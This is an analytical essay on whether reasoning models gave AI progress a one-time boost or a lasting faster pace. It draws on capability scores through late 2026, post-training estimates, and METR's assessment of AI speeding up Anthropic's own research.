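If reasoning models were a single large improvement, forecasters should count it once and then return to the old rate of progress. If they changed the pace itself, forecasters should extrapolate the faster rate, and the two forecasts will be far apart within a few years. For capability, the evidence favours a lasting change, because the faster trend has continued for more than two years. The reason it has continued is less clear, since AI systems have also begun to speed up AI research.

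### What one tenfold gain does to the average

The estimated tenfold gain from reasoning training equals about two years of progress at the old rate of threefold a year, but gains this large are rare. Seven years passed between the transformer in 2017 and o1 in 2024, and a tenfold gain spread over seven years is only a 1.39-fold gain per year (10^(1/7)).

A gain of this size can therefore fit within a steady trend. Suppose small improvements raise efficiency 2.16-fold a year, and a tenfold gain arrives every seven years, which averages 1.39-fold a year. Together they raise efficiency threefold a year, the same as Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models up to 2023. Their data already include one large gain, the transformer, which they estimated raised efficiency about sevenfold.

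An analyst who measured the rate soon after the tenfold gain would get a much higher figure. For this invented example, the table shows the average rate over periods that start just before the gain.

| Length of period | Average efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 22× |
| 2 years | 6.8× |
| 4 years | 3.8× |
| 7 years | 3.0× |

If reasoning models brought a single jump, the measured rate of progress should fall as the measurement period gets longer. If the rate stays high for several years, either more large gains have followed or the pace has changed.

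### Earlier gains from post-training

Other cheap additions had produced large gains before reasoning training did. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after pre-training. They found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The one-time cost of a technique was typically below 1% of the cost of pre-training. The table shows some of their estimates.

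| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10× |
| Training it to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | 1× |
| Generating 100 solutions and choosing one with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200× |
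| Training it on cleaned scientific text and taking a majority vote of its answers | Over 6 on two science benchmarks, over 2,000 on two in mathematics | Over 16× in science, over 64× in mathematics |
| Training it to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 1× |

A tenfold gain in mathematics and science looks unremarkable beside these other gains. However, they often apply to only one kind of task, so multiplying them together would be misleading. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments. Many of their figures are lower bounds because they come from cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. They did not know how the gains would change with scale or how much the techniques would achieve in combination.

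The old estimate of threefold a year left out gains from post-training, so a higher estimate that includes them does not necessarily mean that progress has sped up. But this does not explain why capability scores have grown faster. Developers also post-trained GPT-4 and its successors, so the slower ECI trend before 2024 already includes those gains.

An early Epoch AI essay also describes reasoning models as "continuous with prior innovations", though this claim is mainly about how companies divide their compute rather than how fast AI improves. Ord had suggested that companies might shift most of their compute to serving users, or to generating reasoning to train the next models. The essay argues that neither was likely, because developers already had several ways to trade training compute for inference compute, such as training a smaller model on more data, and none had greatly changed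 the split between the two. It presents reasoning models as part of a long series of innovations that let AI systems take on new tasks.

On this view, forecasters should expect more innovations like reasoning models, but these could still start to come more often. The essay also notes that DeepSeek got its results with very little reinforcement learning, and predicts much better results once companies spend a few orders of magnitude more on it. So an innovation can resemble earlier ones and still start a period of unusually fast progress.

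Redwood Research made a different argument for continuity in May 2025. It noted that the rise in METR's time horizon had been "surprisingly smooth" even though companies had shifted from pre-training to reinforcement learning. New methods seemed to replace old ones without changing the trend, as happens in many industries. METR's later figures weaken this argument because they show time horizons doubling about twice as fast since 2024 as over the full period since 2019.

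### Why the boost might have been temporary

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) argues that companies could increase reasoning training very quickly, but only for a while, because they had used so little compute for it at first. That compute grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. At that pace it would have grown 1,000-fold a year, while the compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Once reasoning training took up most of the compute in those runs, it could grow only as fast as they did.

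How soon this would happen depends on how large reasoning training already was, which most companies do not disclose. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1, whose reinforcement learning took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% as much as pre-training its base model. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning. If reasoning training grew 1,000-fold a year and the largest runs grew fourfold, the gap would close in about 11 months. Epoch AI also thought the gap would probably close by 2026. Redwood Research guessed that companies had enough compute for about 30 times as much reinforcement learning as o3 had received. If they increased it tenfold every four months, they would reach that limit in six months.

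OpenAI's charts suggest that a model's mathematics scores rise by a roughly fixed amount each time the compute for reasoning training increases tenfold. If that pattern holds, slowing the growth of this compute from 1,000-fold to fourfold a year would cut the yearly improvement from reasoning training by 80%.

Epoch AI also gave reasons why growth might stall sooner. Reinforcement learning needs many difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and companies might struggle to find or create enough of them. The training might not improve skills outside mathematics and programming. Experiments to find good problems and training methods might cost far more than the final training run. Redwood Research thought a shortage of suitable problems was already the main limit, and that much depended on whether people had to write new ones or AI systems could generate them.

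Much of the improvement in reasoning models might instead have come from better data and algorithms, in which case progress could stay fast even after compute growth slowed. Comparing o1 with o3 cannot show whether this is true. Redwood Research notes that building o3 probably required many new training problems, and it is unclear whether that work counts as algorithmic progress.

### The trend through 2026

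Capability scores show no sign of the slowdown. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines show an initial jump of 4.7 points, to 137.3 in September 2024. If that jump had been the whole effect, and scores had then risen at the non-reasoning pace of 6.4 points a year, the record in June 2026 would have been about 148. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 actually scored 162. Even at 8.3 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for the period before April 2024, the record would have reached only 152.

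By June 2026, the line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the line for non-reasoning models would have been. The jump accounts for 4.7 of those points and the steeper slope for the other 13.5. This comparison assumes that non-reasoning models would have kept improving at their old pace, which nobody can check because the data for them end in February 2025.

The next question is whether the pace has changed since reasoning models appeared. The table compares record scores over three periods.

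| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini, 136.6 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 14.9 |
| June to November 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | about 27 |

The first two rates are almost identical, but this partly depends on where the periods divide. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. Dividing the data at GPT-5 Pro instead gives a rate of 12.8 points per year before the division and 18.2 after it. The scores up to June 2026 are therefore consistent with a steady pace or a modest acceleration, but not with a return to the old rate.

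The last row is the newest and least certain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on 9 November, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They described the score as higher than the trend would have predicted, but "just one data point". Epoch AI's September trend line gives 167.9 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164.4 to 173.9, so Fable 5.2's score is at the very top of that range.

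Some of this gap may come from revisions to the scores. In September, Epoch AI gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 had 166 by late October, according to an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and Astra had 169 by November. Epoch AI had also introduced a new statistical method, though Bogaart and colleagues say it moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average. If the scale for the best models has shifted up by two or three points since September, Fable 5.2 is only three or four points above the old trend, well within the interval.

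The forecast of a temporary boost has therefore been wrong about capability so far, though it may still be right about compute. Outsiders do not know whether reasoning training has reached the size of the largest training runs, so the expected limit may have come later than Epoch AI thought. Or companies may have reached it on time and compensated with better methods. A surge in the supply of chips is unlikely to explain why the boost has lasted. Bogaart and colleagues report that computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. But a company can increase the compute for one model faster than that by giving it a larger share of its chips.

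METR's time horizon should provide a second check, but the best models have become difficult to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR responded by adding more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

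That contrast limits where the faster trend applies. The Epoch AI essay had predicted rapid progress on problems whose answers are easy to check, and much slower progress on most economically valuable work. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its jobs. Extrapolating the ECI to such work would probably overstate the pace of progress.

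### AI systems that speed up AI research

The faster trend may also have lasted because AI systems now help build their successors. The strongest evidence comes from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included those of unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

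AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the original break, because METR finds the acceleration only from October 2025, more than a year after the first reasoning models, and its baseline already includes the fast progress of 2024 and early 2025. AI assistance better explains why progress did not slow when reasoning training should have approached its limits. It could also be causing a second acceleration.

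Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. In a public document in August 2026, it said that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

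Other researchers cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

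The public scores also suggest that some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with competitors. In October 2025, its best model on the ECI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about three points behind the record. By June 2026, Anthropic held the record. Its best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 and by 22.4 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, about 1.7 times as fast. The record across all companies rose only about 1.4 times as fast after October 2025 as before. A company that is behind can speed up more than the frontier does, partly by adopting methods others have already found.

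METR's finding again raises the question of whether there was one jump or a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores continue along a steeper line. The estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier documents to about 1.9 when the newest unreleased models were included. But these models cover only a few months, and in the invented example above, a single jump would also look like a much faster rate for the first year or two.

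In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported far larger gains in their own work. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These gains don't necessarily conflict with a twofold acceleration in research overall. If AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall pace would double. The remaining 45% would then take up most of the time, so further acceleration would depend on speeding up that part too.

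OpenAI's measurements also show that its agents contribute to research, but unevenly. *Research acceleration* estimates that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them. OpenAI says humans remain central to its research.

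Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than the well-defined tasks in METR's benchmarks. Naam's argument is a serious objection to predicting automated research from time horizons, but less of an objection to METR's finding about Anthropic, which measures how fast new models improve, not how much of the work AI does alone. According to The Indian Express, most of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant.

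Even if Anthropic's acceleration is real, it does not translate directly into a rate of algorithmic progress. If each tenfold increase in effective compute always added the same number of points, the first acceleration in capability would imply that effective compute grew about 172-fold a year. A second acceleration of 1.9 times would raise this to 172^1.9, or about 17,700-fold. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve about 3,500-fold a year, which is not credible. A tenfold increase in effective compute must now add more points than it used to, at least on these benchmarks.

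Another year of capability scores should help distinguish the possibilities. If progress returned to the pace of non-reasoning models, the record would rise from Fable 5.2's 174 to about 180 in November 2027. At the pace since September 2024, it would reach about 188, and at 1.9 times that pace, about 201.
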